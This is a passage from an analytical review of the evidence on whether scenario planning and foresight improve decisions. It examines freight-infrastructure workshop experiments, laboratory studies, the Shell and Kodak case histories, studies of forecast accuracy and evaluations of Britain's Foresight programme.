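| Useful in its scenario | 62 | 39 (63%) | 23 (37%) |
| Wasteful in its scenario | 70 | 22 (31%) | 48 (69%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48%) | 81 (52%) |

So a single scenario tends to shift judgement towards whatever would suit it. The state department's results were similar. The effect is far from uniform, since more than a third of the changes on "useful" investments went in the opposite direction. But it is a reason to be careful with any exercise built on one future, including AI scenarios published as a single storyline.

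What participants read before a scenario exercise may have a similar effect. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* summarises laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates were first shown real but one-sided views of the business environment. The material changed both how they saw the future and the scenarios they wrote. Whoever prepares the reading therefore has some influence over the result, even without intending it.

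Experts were less likely to change the judgements they felt surest about. After one scenario, they changed about 36 per cent of their highest-confidence judgements in both workshops, and more than 70 per cent of the rest.

At the federal agency, experts answered a different questionnaire. For each of the 13 types of infrastructure, they chose among four ways of investing, from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside funds for that type of infrastructure (the most flexible). The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65 per cent before the workshop to 50 per cent after all the scenarios, while the share favouring the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

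### How much of this the scenarios caused

The workshops had no control group that discussed freight without scenarios, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. Some judgements could therefore have changed without the scenarios, since people often give a different answer when asked the same question a week later. If a manager at the hypothetical pump maker is "almost totally certain" on Monday that the firm should build its foundry, and on Friday thinks this "very likely" to be right, that would count as a changed judgement on the port's questionnaire.

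The table suggests that judgements often changed through ordinary inconsistency. More than half of the changes (156 of 288) concerned investments on which the scenario group had reached no clear verdict, and these were split almost evenly between more and less favourable judgements. Only 87 changes, or 30 per cent, were in the direction of the group's verdict, and 45 were against it. The headline figures of 55 and 70 per cent are therefore poor measures of the scenarios' effect, and the difference in the direction of changes between useful and wasteful investments is a better one.

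Inconsistency could also explain why the most confident judgements changed half as often. If 72 per cent of answers drifted by one step between questionnaires, half towards more confidence and half towards less, only 36 per cent of answers at the top of the scale would change, because those can only drift down. That is almost exactly the share that did change. Phadnis and colleagues accept that the result may partly reflect the design of the study. They also suggest that experts discount a scenario that contradicts what they already believe, which may well be true, but these figures are little evidence for it.

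The single-scenario result is more reliable because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random. Phadnis and colleagues report that each group's departure from the average had a probability of less than one in a thousand of arising by chance. Their published counts seem to give higher probabilities, roughly one in a hundred for useful investments and one in 170 for wasteful ones. But comparing useful and wasteful investments directly gives a probability below one in a thousand, so the counts still support the finding, at least if we treat each judgement as independent.

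A more serious problem is that the researchers judged which investments were useful by the votes of the same experts who then filled in the questionnaire. An expert who has just put a stack of chips on a rail line in front of colleagues, and explained why, may recommend it afterwards to be consistent. A cleaner test would compare how opinion of a single rail line changed in groups given different scenarios. The random assignment made this comparison possible, but the article does not report it. Even that test couldn't fully separate the effect of the scenario from that of the discussion it provoked, although a company buying a workshop would get both.

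The result on flexibility is the most relevant to preparedness, but also the most fragile. It rests on 351 pairs of answers from only 27 experts, who each answered for 13 types of infrastructure before and after the workshop. The statistical test treated all 702 answers as if they came from different people, even though an expert who likes to keep options open on ports will probably like to do so on highways too. The thesis that first reported these experiments, *Influencing managerial cognition and decisions using scenarios for long-range planning* (Phadnis, 2012), also found that managers with different ways of thinking came up with very different strategies.

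Support for the least flexible option fell by 53 answers. Four experts who each changed their answers on all 13 types would account for 52 of them. The fall could also have come from most of the 27 experts changing their answers on two types each, which would be much more convincing. To find out which happened, the researchers would need to calculate the overall change in each expert's answers and compare the 27 results.

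The experts also read in the questionnaire that the four options differed in flexibility. After spending a day on how uncertain the future is, some may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for. Even so, half of the answers favoured the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was too run-down to wait, or that scenarios may have a limited effect.

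### What the student experiments found

Before the freight studies, two experiments had reached opposite conclusions about how scenarios affect confidence. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to estimate quantities such as a company's market share, and to give a range around each estimate. After working with scenarios they gave wider ranges, which suggested they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast social trends, such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago, 50 years ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

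Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and because Schoemaker's students knew more about the subjects they were estimating. "Confidence" may also mean two different things here. Someone who has read a detailed story about Chicago in 2046 may feel surer of their best guess and still accept that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

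Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work through the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than one of the events within it. A bare statement that solar pumps will take half the market may seem far-fetched. A story that adds a drought, a cheap Chinese panel and a bankrupt diesel supplier feels more likely, although each added detail makes it less so. People who have written such a story might then widen their range of estimates to include its outcome. If this is right, scenarios use the conjunction fallacy to correct another error, the tendency to set ranges that are too narrow.

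Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they tried a similar experiment and did not reproduce Schoemaker's result. They count the freight studies as further evidence against the conjunction fallacy, but those studies are weak evidence on that point because they measured experts' confidence in recommendations, not the width of their estimates.

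In the best-designed of the student experiments, Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. Scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a board might approve a foundry described as having "an 80 per cent chance of paying for itself" but reject the same foundry if it is described as having "a 20 per cent chance of losing money". The students who used scenarios also rated their own decisions as better, but self-ratings are much weaker evidence.

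Derbyshire and colleagues object that Meissner and Wulf used the random assignment of students to justify claiming that their results would apply widely. Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, but it does not mean that results from management students in a classroom exercise will hold for executives in a real strategy meeting.

### Trials since 2024

Two recent experiments are more directly relevant to disruptive change. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had people play a business game over several rounds in which a previously successful strategy stopped working. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring decisions, because the players had to act on their views and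 face the results.

The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. This is discouraging because the companies with the most to lose from a disruptive technology are often those that have done best with the existing one. Because the game was designed to make switching the right choice, the experiment also couldn't detect the harm the exercise might do by making managers readier to abandon a strategy that still worked.

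Derbyshire, Belton, Dhami and Önkal ran three controlled experiments between them as part of one project. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025), from the same project, tested the step of the usual scenario method in which planners choose the most extreme outcomes that are still "plausible". Advocates of the method prefer "plausible" to "probable" because they believe it frees people to think beyond past experience.

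The researchers recruited 264 graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In September 2021 the participants studied diagrams of what drives British house prices and Covid-19 deaths in England. They then saw the current figures and named a high and a low value for a date six or twelve months ahead. The researchers split them at random into three groups and asked one for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and the third for "surprising" ones.

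The gap between the high and low values for house prices averaged roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising", at a time when the median price was about £264,000. "Surprising" also produced wider ranges for Covid-19 deaths, though a few very large answers seem to have driven much of that result. More complicated diagrams made no difference.

Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat "plausible" much like "probable", and recommend that scenario planners ask for surprising outcomes instead. The first claim is slightly too strong, because the "plausible" ranges for house prices were somewhat wider than the "probable" ones, and the difference was significant by the study's own test. Still, asking for "surprising" outcomes had a much larger effect and requires changing only one word.

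It is less clear that wider ranges are better. The researchers compared only the widths of the ranges, although they could have checked how many contained the true figure, since both target dates had passed long before they published. Anyone can guarantee being right by giving a wide enough range. If the pump maker's planner reports that solar pumps will take between 1 and 95 per cent of the market, the board learns very little about whether to build the foundry.

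### Whether experiments suit scenario planning

Some scholars doubt that we can learn much about scenario planning from experiments. The management theorist Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that laboratories remove the complexity that determines how organisations behave. The effects of scenario planning may depend on several days of argument among colleagues who know one another and understand the business they are discussing. A twenty-minute online questionnaire completed alone reproduces little of this.

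Derbyshire and colleagues accepted much of this in 2023 but thought foresight researchers could still test the steps of a scenario exercise separately, as medical researchers test each treatment even when patients do best on a combination. They wanted to keep case studies, which can suggest how a change came about, and use experiments to test those explanations. Because no two workshops are alike, they did not expect exact replication. They proposed testing the same idea in many settings and seeing which conclusion most of the results supported.

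In response, Salo (2023) worked out how many people this would take in *On the boundaries of experimental research on scenario planning*. Comparing few scenarios with many, numbers with words, students with managers, and strangers with close colleagues gives 16 combinations. With five people to a group, researchers would need 80 participants to observe each combination once, and 800 to observe each one ten times, which would still be a small study. No one could take part twice, because the first exercise would influence how they approached the second.

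Salo concluded that experiments can reveal general patterns but can't reliably predict what a particular method will do for a particular organisation. Like Rohrbeck and Kum, he thought that some organisations need foresight more than others. In a stable industry, scenario planning might change how managers think, as intended, and still waste their time, but it would be counted as a success in an experiment that measured only their thinking. Salo nevertheless wanted more experiments, since even modest findings could improve the standard designs that planners reuse.

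Schoemaker was more critical in *Exploring scenario planning through controlled experimentation* (2023). In a reply also titled *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues quote his complaint that they had ignored Kuhn and Sniezek and had "falsely claimed" that the freight studies contradicted his own. They answered that they had said only that the freight studies "did not replicate" his result, which is not the same as finding the opposite. They agreed that he had never directly tested the conjunction fallacy and that anyone comparing experiments should explain how they differ, and added that his 1993 article would have been the best place to give the details.

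Schoemaker has the stronger argument about the freight studies, which differed too much from his own to count for or against his explanation. But the researchers had little evidence to debate. Thirty years after his article, they were still discussing a handful of experiments, most of which measured different things.

Another proposal is to study failures. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls published success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" because they show neither the limits of scenario planning nor how it works. Careful accounts of failed exercises would help show both and would cost far less than an experiment with 800 managers, though they would share the other limits of case studies.

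### From a changed answer to a changed decision

Derbyshire and colleagues think experimenters should study individuals and not firms, because a firm is unlikely to change its strategy unless the people in it first see the world differently. That is usually true, and it makes changed judgements worth measuring. An exercise that left every expert's view exactly as it was would be unlikely to alter what an agency builds. (It might do so occasionally, by giving a manager who already had doubts an occasion to voice them.)

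But many judgements can change without affecting the decision. At the state transport department, 55 per cent of judgements changed, yet 73 per cent of the final recommendations were still to invest. An agency that followed the majority might have ended up with nearly the same list of projects as before. At the port, an expert who went from 95 to 85 per cent sure would count as having changed their judgement, even though their advice was the same.

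The experts also had little at stake. They were not accountable for their recommendations, as Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge, and took part in only one workshop. A port director who recommends cancelling a terminal may have to face the contractor, the union and the colleague who proposed it. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful scenario exercise with a failed one and describes how managers avoid such conflicts by putting off the choice, passing it to someone else or talking up the failing strategy. It found that interviews before the exercise could help show whether an organisation was ready to act on the results.

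Scenarios may also change expert judgement for the worse. The freight experts were planning for the next 30 years, so no one yet knows whether their new advice was better. Flexibility also costs money, and the pump maker's adaptable housing would not be worth paying for if the possible saving were a tenth as large.

Derbyshire and colleagues say their ideal experiment would take place inside a real company and be repeated at several others. It would be more informative if the researchers also recorded what the company did next. Suppose a transport agency had 40 projects to review. It could randomly choose 20 to review with scenarios and review the other 20 in the usual way, with different panels of similar experts. A year later, anyone with access to the budget could count how many projects in each group the agency had cancelled, delayed or redesigned. The freight researchers worked with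 real agencies and projects, but they took no measurements after the day of the experiment.

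## Shell before the oil shock and Kodak before digital photography

Unlike the freight experiments, company histories follow an organisation for years after it looked ahead. The two best known, those of Shell and Kodak, look different from their popular versions when we examine what each company decided and when. People remember Shell as the oil company whose planners saw the 1973 crisis coming, and Kodak as the film company that invented the digital camera and then ignored it. Chermack and colleagues note that Shell's example also encouraged many other organisations to take up scenario planning.

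### What Shell's planners saw

In the late 1960s Shell planned six years ahead and assumed that its markets would keep growing. Because oil facilities take a long time to build, it also tried longer studies. One looked at the year 2000, and in another a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors looked 15 years ahead. Wack, who was then working for Shell in France, reports that both studies concluded that the long period of plentiful oil would soon end as spare capacity ran out, and that producers around the Persian Gulf would then be able to restrict supply and raise the price.

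Shell's official forecasts still assumed low oil prices. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, describes the planning books of the period in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). A forecast from January 1971 did not allow for oil above $2.75 a barrel in 1975 or $3.50 in 1985. Sir David Barran, the chairman of one of Shell's two parent companies, had asked the planners about long-term prices. He had also asked Jefferson, who then worked with him at another organisation and guessed $10 to $12.

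By mid-1971 the planners had sent their first oil-price scenarios to senior executives. Harvard Business Review (2013) recounts that the head of planning brought Wack in around this time to get the executives' attention. The first set Wack describes gave the executives nothing to act on, so his team studied how much oil each producing country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could spend, while Indonesia needed the money but had much less oil. The planners found no country with both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so none had a good reason to pump as much as importers would want.

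In September 1972, Shell's planners presented six new scenarios to its top managers. Three assumed a disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with oil producers was due for renegotiation, and differed in how the world responded. The other three assumed that there would be enough oil, and the planners wrote them largely to show how unlikely that was. One required about ten years of low economic growth. Another, called "three miracles", required large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to exhaust their reserves to suit their customers, and no wars or accidents.

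### What Shell did about it

The top managers decided to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries informally. Wack's team then presented the scenarios to the next level of management, in long meetings that seemed to go well. Over the following months, however, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's "critical decision centers" were acting on the scenarios. Many executives were reluctant to slow the building of refineries and tankers while the economy was booming. The planners concluded that governments would react only once the crisis arrived.

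According to Wack, the breakthrough came with the 1973 scenarios, which compared Shell to a canoeist approaching "the rapids". The planners told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners and marketers that theirs would become a low-growth industry. Jefferson, however, writes that a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term "the rapids" and that it first appeared in a planning book issued in October 1974, a year after the oil embargo began. In the January 1973 book, even the highest scenario had oil reaching only $6.15, while the actual rise was in line with Jefferson's guess of $10 to $12. A May 1973 paper did warn of a threat to the industrialised world, but it called its scenario "an extreme assumption" and was addressed mainly to governments.

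Jefferson joined Shell after the embargo began, so he did not see the 1973 presentations, but he cites dated documents, while Wack was writing 12 years later. The dates matter because managers who first read about the rapids in October 1974 were already in the crisis. Even if Wack's dates are right, the scenarios' effect is hard to separate from the embargo's, since he says the events of October 1973 convinced any managers who still had doubts.

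Shell (2013) makes the largest financial claim. In this book marking 40 years of its scenarios, the company credits them with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. Such decisions are relevant evidence, but most of the savings probably came after the embargo. Wack says a new oil facility typically takes five years to bring into service, so a refinery due to open in late 1973 would have been under way since 1968. The September 1972 presentation came only 13 months before the embargo. Scenarios could still have helped Shell cut back sooner than its rivals in 1974 and 1975, when every oil company knew about the crisis. A historian could test this by comparing the dates on which each major company cancelled refineries and tankers.

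The investment most clearly linked to the scenarios left Shell worse off. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Jefferson describes the purchase as costly and says that the scenario work led to it. The former head of planning also recalled that this work had "resulted directly" in Shell's coal and nuclear investments. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's share.

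Other effects were more favourable. Wack says the scenarios persuaded Shell to give its national companies more independence, because the shock would affect each country differently, and that this helped them adjust faster. According to the introduction to his article, other companies stockpiled oil in 1981, after war broke out between Iran and Iraq, while Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. Jefferson recalls a smaller case from the mid-1970s, when Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion. Partly by using the scenarios, he convinced its planners that customers were only refilling their stocks and the market had not really recovered. He doesn't say how much investment this saved.

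### Did scenarios make Shell a leader?

Admirers of scenario planning often credit it with more. The management magazine strategy+business writes that scenario planning warned Shell's directors of the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. This list of successes means little without the failures. Shell's planners wrote several scenarios at a time over many years, so some were bound to resemble later events. In January 1976 they expected nuclear power to approach half of electricity generation by 1990, although they also included a "nuclear disappointment" case. Jefferson also recalls that Wack took seriously a scenario called "New Belle Epoque", which most of the team thought too optimistic.

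Futures Garden's web page *Scenario Planning* repeats the claim that Shell rose from seventh to second among the major oil companies, and adds that scholars dispute whether scenarios were the cause. It's unclear what the ranking measures. Shell was already second to Exxon in sales before the embargo, so it can have risen only by some other measure, such as profitability. Producer governments also took over many oil concessions in the 1970s, and a company that owned less of that oil could have moved up simply because it lost less than its rivals.

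The evidence is strongest for Shell's first two steps. Its planners noticed a real change and explained it well, although they expected it two years later than it happened and were still forecasting too low a price in January 1973. The process failed mainly at the third step before the embargo, because two-thirds of the decision centres carried on as before. Shell may well have reacted faster than its rivals once the embargo began, but the accounts by Wack, Jefferson and the company don't include the comparison needed to show this.

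### What Kodak knew

Kodak's managers had much longer to prepare. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) uses company archives and interviews with 27 decision-makers, who had spent an average of 24 years at the firm, to reconstruct what the managers knew. In 1975 Kodak engineer Steve Sasson completed a prototype of the first portable digital camera. The company patented it but did not put it on sale. The camera was expensive, its pictures were poor, and managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television screen.

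By 1978 Kodak had forecast that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. Sony demonstrated an electronic camera in 1981, and that year Vince Barabba, a Kodak executive, led an internal study of the threat. According to *How Kodak Failed* (2018), an article based on Barabba's later book, the study found that Kodak had about ten years to prepare.

The 1978 forecast was very accurate. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, report that world sales of digital cameras first passed a million in 1999 and overtook sales of film cameras in 2002. The ten-year warning was, if anything, too urgent, because if Kodak had been fully ready by 1991, it would have waited another eight years for digital camera sales to pass a million.

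### What Kodak tried

Kodak spent $28.7 billion on research and development between 1966 and 2006, more than 5 per cent of its revenue. This covered all its products, but a substantial part went to digital technology. Vinokurova and Kapoor's two accounts and an article by Willy Shih, who once ran Kodak's consumer digital business, describe the following attempts to move beyond film.

| Attempt | Result |
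|---|---|
| Sterling Drug, a pharmaceutical company, bought for $5.1 billion in 1988 | Sold in parts in 1994 for about $6.2 billion |
| Professional digital cameras, from 1991 | 974 sold by 1994, at $20,000 to $25,000 each; the division had still made no profit by 2002 |
| Photo CD, a disc of scanned film pictures, 1992 | Few consumers bought it |
| Consumer digital cameras, from 1994 | Largest US market share in 2004 and 2005, but the digital business did not break even until 2003 |
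| Advanced Photo System, a film format with digital features, 1996 | Kodak and its partners sold fewer than half of the eight million cameras they expected in 1997 |
| Inkjet printers, 2007 | Kodak left the business after filing for bankruptcy in 2012 |

Kodak's chief executive, George Fisher, had expected the digital business to break even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year. Fisher later said that Kodak had expected digital photography to come fast and had needed an "interim strategy" when it didn't. At Shell, Wack's team had written two scenarios in which the oil disruption came five or 15 years late, to measure how much the company would regret preparing too early. Fisher's remark suggests that Kodak had no comparable plan for a late arrival.

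### Two explanations of Kodak's failure

The popular explanation is that Kodak's managers ignored the warning because they wanted to protect the film business. *How Kodak Failed* quotes Sasson's summary of their reaction to his camera as "that's cute—but don't tell anyone about it". Vinokurova and Kapoor report that when Sasson's supervisor asked in the late 1970s whether the work should continue, the head of the division replied "Yes, and I hope you will fail". Kamal Munir, who has studied Kodak for more than a decade, says in the University of Cambridge's *The rise and fall of Kodak’s moment* that the company's share of the US film market and its gross margins on film were both almost 70 per cent. Several of its later products also kept customers buying film. The Photo CD depended on film, and Kodak and its partners spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the film-based Advanced Photo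 System when digital cameras were already on sale.

Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, rejects this explanation. He argues that Kodak's managers saw the shift to digital and acted on it, but that nothing they could sell would have replaced film's profits. When he joined the company in 1997, he found senior managers constantly tracking how fast digital was replacing film. They said little about it in public because they feared that shops would stop giving film shelf space.

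Film was hard to make. Workers coated wide rolls of plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals, at high speed and in the dark, and only two other companies could seriously compete with Kodak. Digital cameras were much easier to make, because a good engineer could assemble one from purchased components. Hundreds of companies entered the market and prices fell. At a gross margin of 70 per cent, $100 of film sales produces $70 of gross profit. If cameras earned a margin of 15 per cent, Kodak would have had to sell about $467 worth to make the same profit.

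Kodak's film business was also expensive to shrink. Shih remembers a year's sales of one type of film falling below a single production batch. Smaller batches wasted more time and material on setting up the machines, but dropping a type of film pushed its users towards digital.

Each explanation comes partly from someone with a reputation to defend. Barabba led the study that Kodak supposedly ignored, and Shih ran the consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003. Vinokurova and Kapoor also relied on former Kodak staff, who might prefer to remember that they saw the change coming, but they checked these memories against annual reports, speeches and other documents. They found some of the reluctance that the popular story describes, especially in the 1970s, and much less later. This seems the best reading of the evidence, because a company that was ignoring digital photography would not have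 lost $440 million on it in one year.

Shih's account still leaves open whether Kodak could have used its foresight better. Its managers looked for a business nearly as profitable as film, and there may not have been one. They could have accepted a smaller company, or sold Kodak while film was still making money. Fisher did look for a buyer in the mid-1990s, but talks with companies including Xerox, Intel and Procter & Gamble did not lead to a sale. (Kodak's market value exceeded $26 billion in 1996.) Shih suggests that Kodak could also have applied its skill in chemistry and coating to other materials, as its Japanese rival Fujifilm did. But Kodak spun off its industrial chemicals subsidiary, Eastman Chemical, in 1994, and Eastman has since become a major company.

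Comparing Kodak with Fujifilm casts doubt on the idea that foresight decided which company survived. Fujifilm, which did survive, spent a share of its sales on research similar to Kodak's and also moved into pharmaceuticals. Kodak borrowed money to enter the drug business, shortly before a wave of mergers created much larger competitors.

Kodak was also worse at foreseeing the next change. Shih concedes that its managers did not fully recognise how digital photography would affect printing. Kodak launched its inkjet printers in 2007, the year of the first iPhone, and smartphones soon reduced the need for printed photographs and separate cameras.

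### How accurate are technology forecasts usually?

Kodak's 1978 forecast would be more impressive if most such forecasts were wrong. Two studies have compared large sets of old forecasts with what happened.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) collected forecasts from government documents and other published sources. They turned each into a claim they could check, then recorded whether the event had happened and how far off the predicted date was. Of the nine features they examined, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Numerical forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best for predicting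 when. Forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too early as too late.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found more encouraging results for long-range forecasting. They asked experts to use openly available information to rate the accuracy of forecasts published in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The experts rated overall accuracy as quite high, though it differed sharply between information technologies and those meant to have physical effects.

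Neither study shows how often forecasts in general come true, because both could include only published forecasts that were specific enough to check. High accuracy may also mean that the forecasts were easy. A prediction in 1995 that soldiers would have better night vision by 2020, for example, was unlikely to be wrong. The ratings in Kott and Perconti's study also depended on experts who already knew most of the outcomes and may have read vague forecasts generously.

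Still, the two studies suggest that Kodak was not alone in foreseeing a technology decades ahead, although predicting the right decade was probably less common. In January 1977, Shell's planners similarly identified solar panels as the only alternative to oil whose costs were likely to fall steeply, and expected them to have no major impact before the first decades of the twenty-first century.

Markets and money seem harder to forecast. In 1958 a Kodak manager predicted that offices worldwide would eventually use a million copiers, based on how many of its own machines Kodak used. He had not allowed for Xerox, which introduced a far better copier the next year and transformed the market. Wack cites a review of the best-known American economic forecasters, who did quite well for more than half of the time after 1970 but made large errors on four occasions, including the recessions of the mid-1970s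 and 1982. In the summer of 1981 the typical forecast for 1982 was growth of 2.1 per cent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent. Kodak's managers had an accurate forecast about the technology, but they also needed to know when customers would switch and who would make money from it, which the forecast did not cover.

### Why two famous cases are not enough

Kodak failed mainly at the last of the five steps. It noticed digital photography early, judged correctly that it would replace film and committed large sums, but the spending did not produce a business that could replace film's profits. At the third step, Shell's planners struggled to get most managers to change their decisions before the embargo. Yet Shell prospered and Kodak went bankrupt, so someone who knew only how well each company had followed the five steps could easily have predicted the opposite.

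The two companies fared differently partly because they faced different problems. The oil shock made Shell's oil more valuable, and its customers had few alternatives for years, whereas digital photography made Kodak's film unnecessary. Good foresight would probably have been worth more to Shell than to Kodak even if both had used it equally well.

The cases are also famous because of how they ended. Wack mentions another, unnamed major oil company that spent more than most on studying the future and had a good reputation for it. In 1978 it forecast a range for world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside that range. Management writers have had little reason to retell that story, and nobody knows how many similar cases there are. Company surveys such as Rohrbeck and Kum's have serious weaknesses, but they include firms that are not famous.

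## Evaluations of Britain's technology foresight programme

Governments have no profits or share price by which to judge their foresight, so evaluators look for its effect on strategies, budgets and officials. Britain offers more of this evidence than most countries because its government has run a national programme, Foresight, since 1994, and reviewers have examined it several times. The Government Office for Science still uses the name for its long projects on questions that cut across ministries. Reviewers mostly praise the quality of this work but disagree about how often the projects changed what ministers or departments decided.

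### Three versions of the programme

The programme began as a way to choose research priorities. In *One, two, three*, an article praising the programme he had helped to create, William Stewart wrote that Britain carried out 5 per cent of the world's research with 1 per cent of its population, and faced growing competition from the United States and Asia. Panels from universities, industry and national laboratories held workshops, sent questionnaires and recommended priorities, which the government hoped research funders and companies would adopt.

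The UK Parliament's science office estimated that the programme cost over £6 million in staff time and consultancy, and thought participants' time was probably worth more. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked for an independent appraisal and a cost-benefit analysis before anyone repeated the exercise. *Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013), a review for the innovation foundation Nesta, summarises the later evaluations and mentions no cost-benefit analysis.

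The second version, planned to start in 1999, focused on building networks between universities and industry. Cassingena Harper calls it less successful. Its sponsors originally wanted to evaluate it with a set of indicators but chose a gentler approach because the participants were unpaid volunteers who might find the scrutiny intrusive.

In 2002 the government relaunched Foresight to advise its own ministries. The new team took one topic at a time, usually for about two years. The government's chief scientific adviser gave each project authority, and a department sponsored it. For example, slides from the Foresight and Horizon Scanning Centre (2006) name the health department as sponsor of a project on brain science and drugs, with four other departments involved. Academics reviewed the science, and a small core team combined their reviews with scenarios in a final report. Senior civil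 servants helped oversee the work. The team then handed the findings to the departments, which were supposed to act on them but did not have to.

### What evaluators found in 2006 and 2008

Researchers at the University of Manchester evaluated the relaunched programme in 2006. According to Cassingena Harper, they used a formal study and evidence from stakeholders and project teams, and separated immediate effects, such as new contacts, from later effects on policy and research funding. They concluded that the programme had "directly informed national policies and programmes" and had introduced some senior policymakers to scientists for the first time. This finding is favourable but fairly weak, because informing policymakers does not necessarily change their decisions.

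Two years later, Foresight commissioned a more detailed review from the London School of Economics. Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008), in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, studied eight projects completed since 2002. They did about 50 interviews, surveyed researchers and users, and counted references to each project in the press and on government and university websites. The table gives their overall rating of each project and the most concrete result within government that they report.

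| Project | Overall impact | Most concrete result in government |
|---|---|---|
| Future Flooding (2004) | Major and consistent | Helped make the case for more flood spending |
| Tackling Obesities (2007) | Major and consistent | Informed the 2008 obesity strategy |
| Infectious Diseases (2006) | Major but uneven | £1.5 million for a handheld disease detector |
| Brain Science and Addiction (2005) | Major but uneven | None found |
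| Intelligent Infrastructure (2006) | Moderate | About £1.6 million from the transport department for related research |
| Cyber Trust (2004) | Moderate | Officials proposed cyber-security as a priority for networks linking business and research |
| Cognitive Systems (2002) | Moderate | None found in departments, though research councils invited grant proposals |
| Electromagnetic Spectrum (2004) | Low or uncertain | Possible use by the Ministry of Defence |

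Dunleavy and colleagues rated the impact of Brain Science as major, largely because many organisations mentioned it, yet they found no specific effect on government policy in their interviews. A mention of a report on a web page is poor evidence that anyone used it. Across all eight projects, the business department, which housed the Foresight team, referred to Foresight more often than any other central government body.

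The interviews are better evidence, partly because Dunleavy and colleagues checked some of the claims. One researcher told them that the transport department had built the Intelligent Infrastructure scenarios into its business planning, but they could find nobody at the department to confirm it. The government published its obesity strategy only three months after the Foresight report, so officials had probably written much of the strategy already. The project's lead researchers also sat on panels that oversaw the strategy, which gave them a direct way to influence it. One researcher called the report a "strong blueprint" for the strategy, while another doubted that the strategy had used much of the report.

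Many projects lost momentum when they were handed over to departments. Some major departments openly refused to take part in relevant projects, and others lost interest afterwards. One interviewee complained of building relationships with officials who moved to other jobs six months later. Another said of the Brain Science project that "there was a fanfare and then it went flat". Dunleavy and colleagues could not establish how projects divided their money, but research appeared to take up much of it. They recommended reserving roughly 30 to 40 per cent of each budget for follow-up.

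### Future Flooding and the Treasury's money

The Future Flooding project has the strongest claim to have changed policy. It looked 30 to 100 years ahead and used four scenarios that differed in how Britain was governed and what its people valued. In the worst case, with policy unchanged, floods would cause £27 billion of damage a year by the 2080s. A combination of measures could reduce this to about £2 billion. Stronger engineered defences would cost roughly £70 billion more over 80 years, or just under £0.9 billion a year.

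The team published its report in April 2004. In March 2005 the government issued *Making Space for Water*, a strategy for flooding and coastal erosion in England. When Dunleavy and colleagues asked what the strategy had taken from the project, several key officials independently named the scale of investment needed. Officials also mentioned urban drainage, land management and planning rules for building on flood plains. Many of these ideas were years old, as was the idea of combining physical defences with measures such as financial incentives. Officials credited Foresight with making that combined approach mainstream in government.

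The Treasury then increased the flood budget, but Dunleavy and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the increase. They report in one place that spending rose from £500 million to £800 million a year for three years, and in another that the Treasury added £200 million, bringing the total to £800 million over three years. Spending £800 million a year would total £2.4 billion over three years, three times the second figure. They also call the evidence that Foresight influenced the budget "unmistakeable" in one passage, but elsewhere claim only "some degree of specific impact".

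No interviewee thought that Foresight alone had secured the money. Serious floods in 2000 had already put the subject on the agenda. The environment ministry (Defra) and the Environment Agency had been modelling flood risk since 2001, and the project reused some of their models and data. Many of the project's researchers also took part in the consultation on the strategy. One official estimated that Foresight was "30 to 40 per cent significant" among the research the government used. Another said that without it officials would have done a less thorough job but "would have eventually got round to it".

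Future Flooding probably made the strategy more thorough, brought some of it forward and strengthened the case for spending. That is a real change in a decision, although no one knows how large. The account of the Treasury's decision quotes academics and officials but nobody identified as working at the Treasury. A better test would compare the request Defra was planning before April 2004 with the one it made afterwards, and check which figures the Treasury used.

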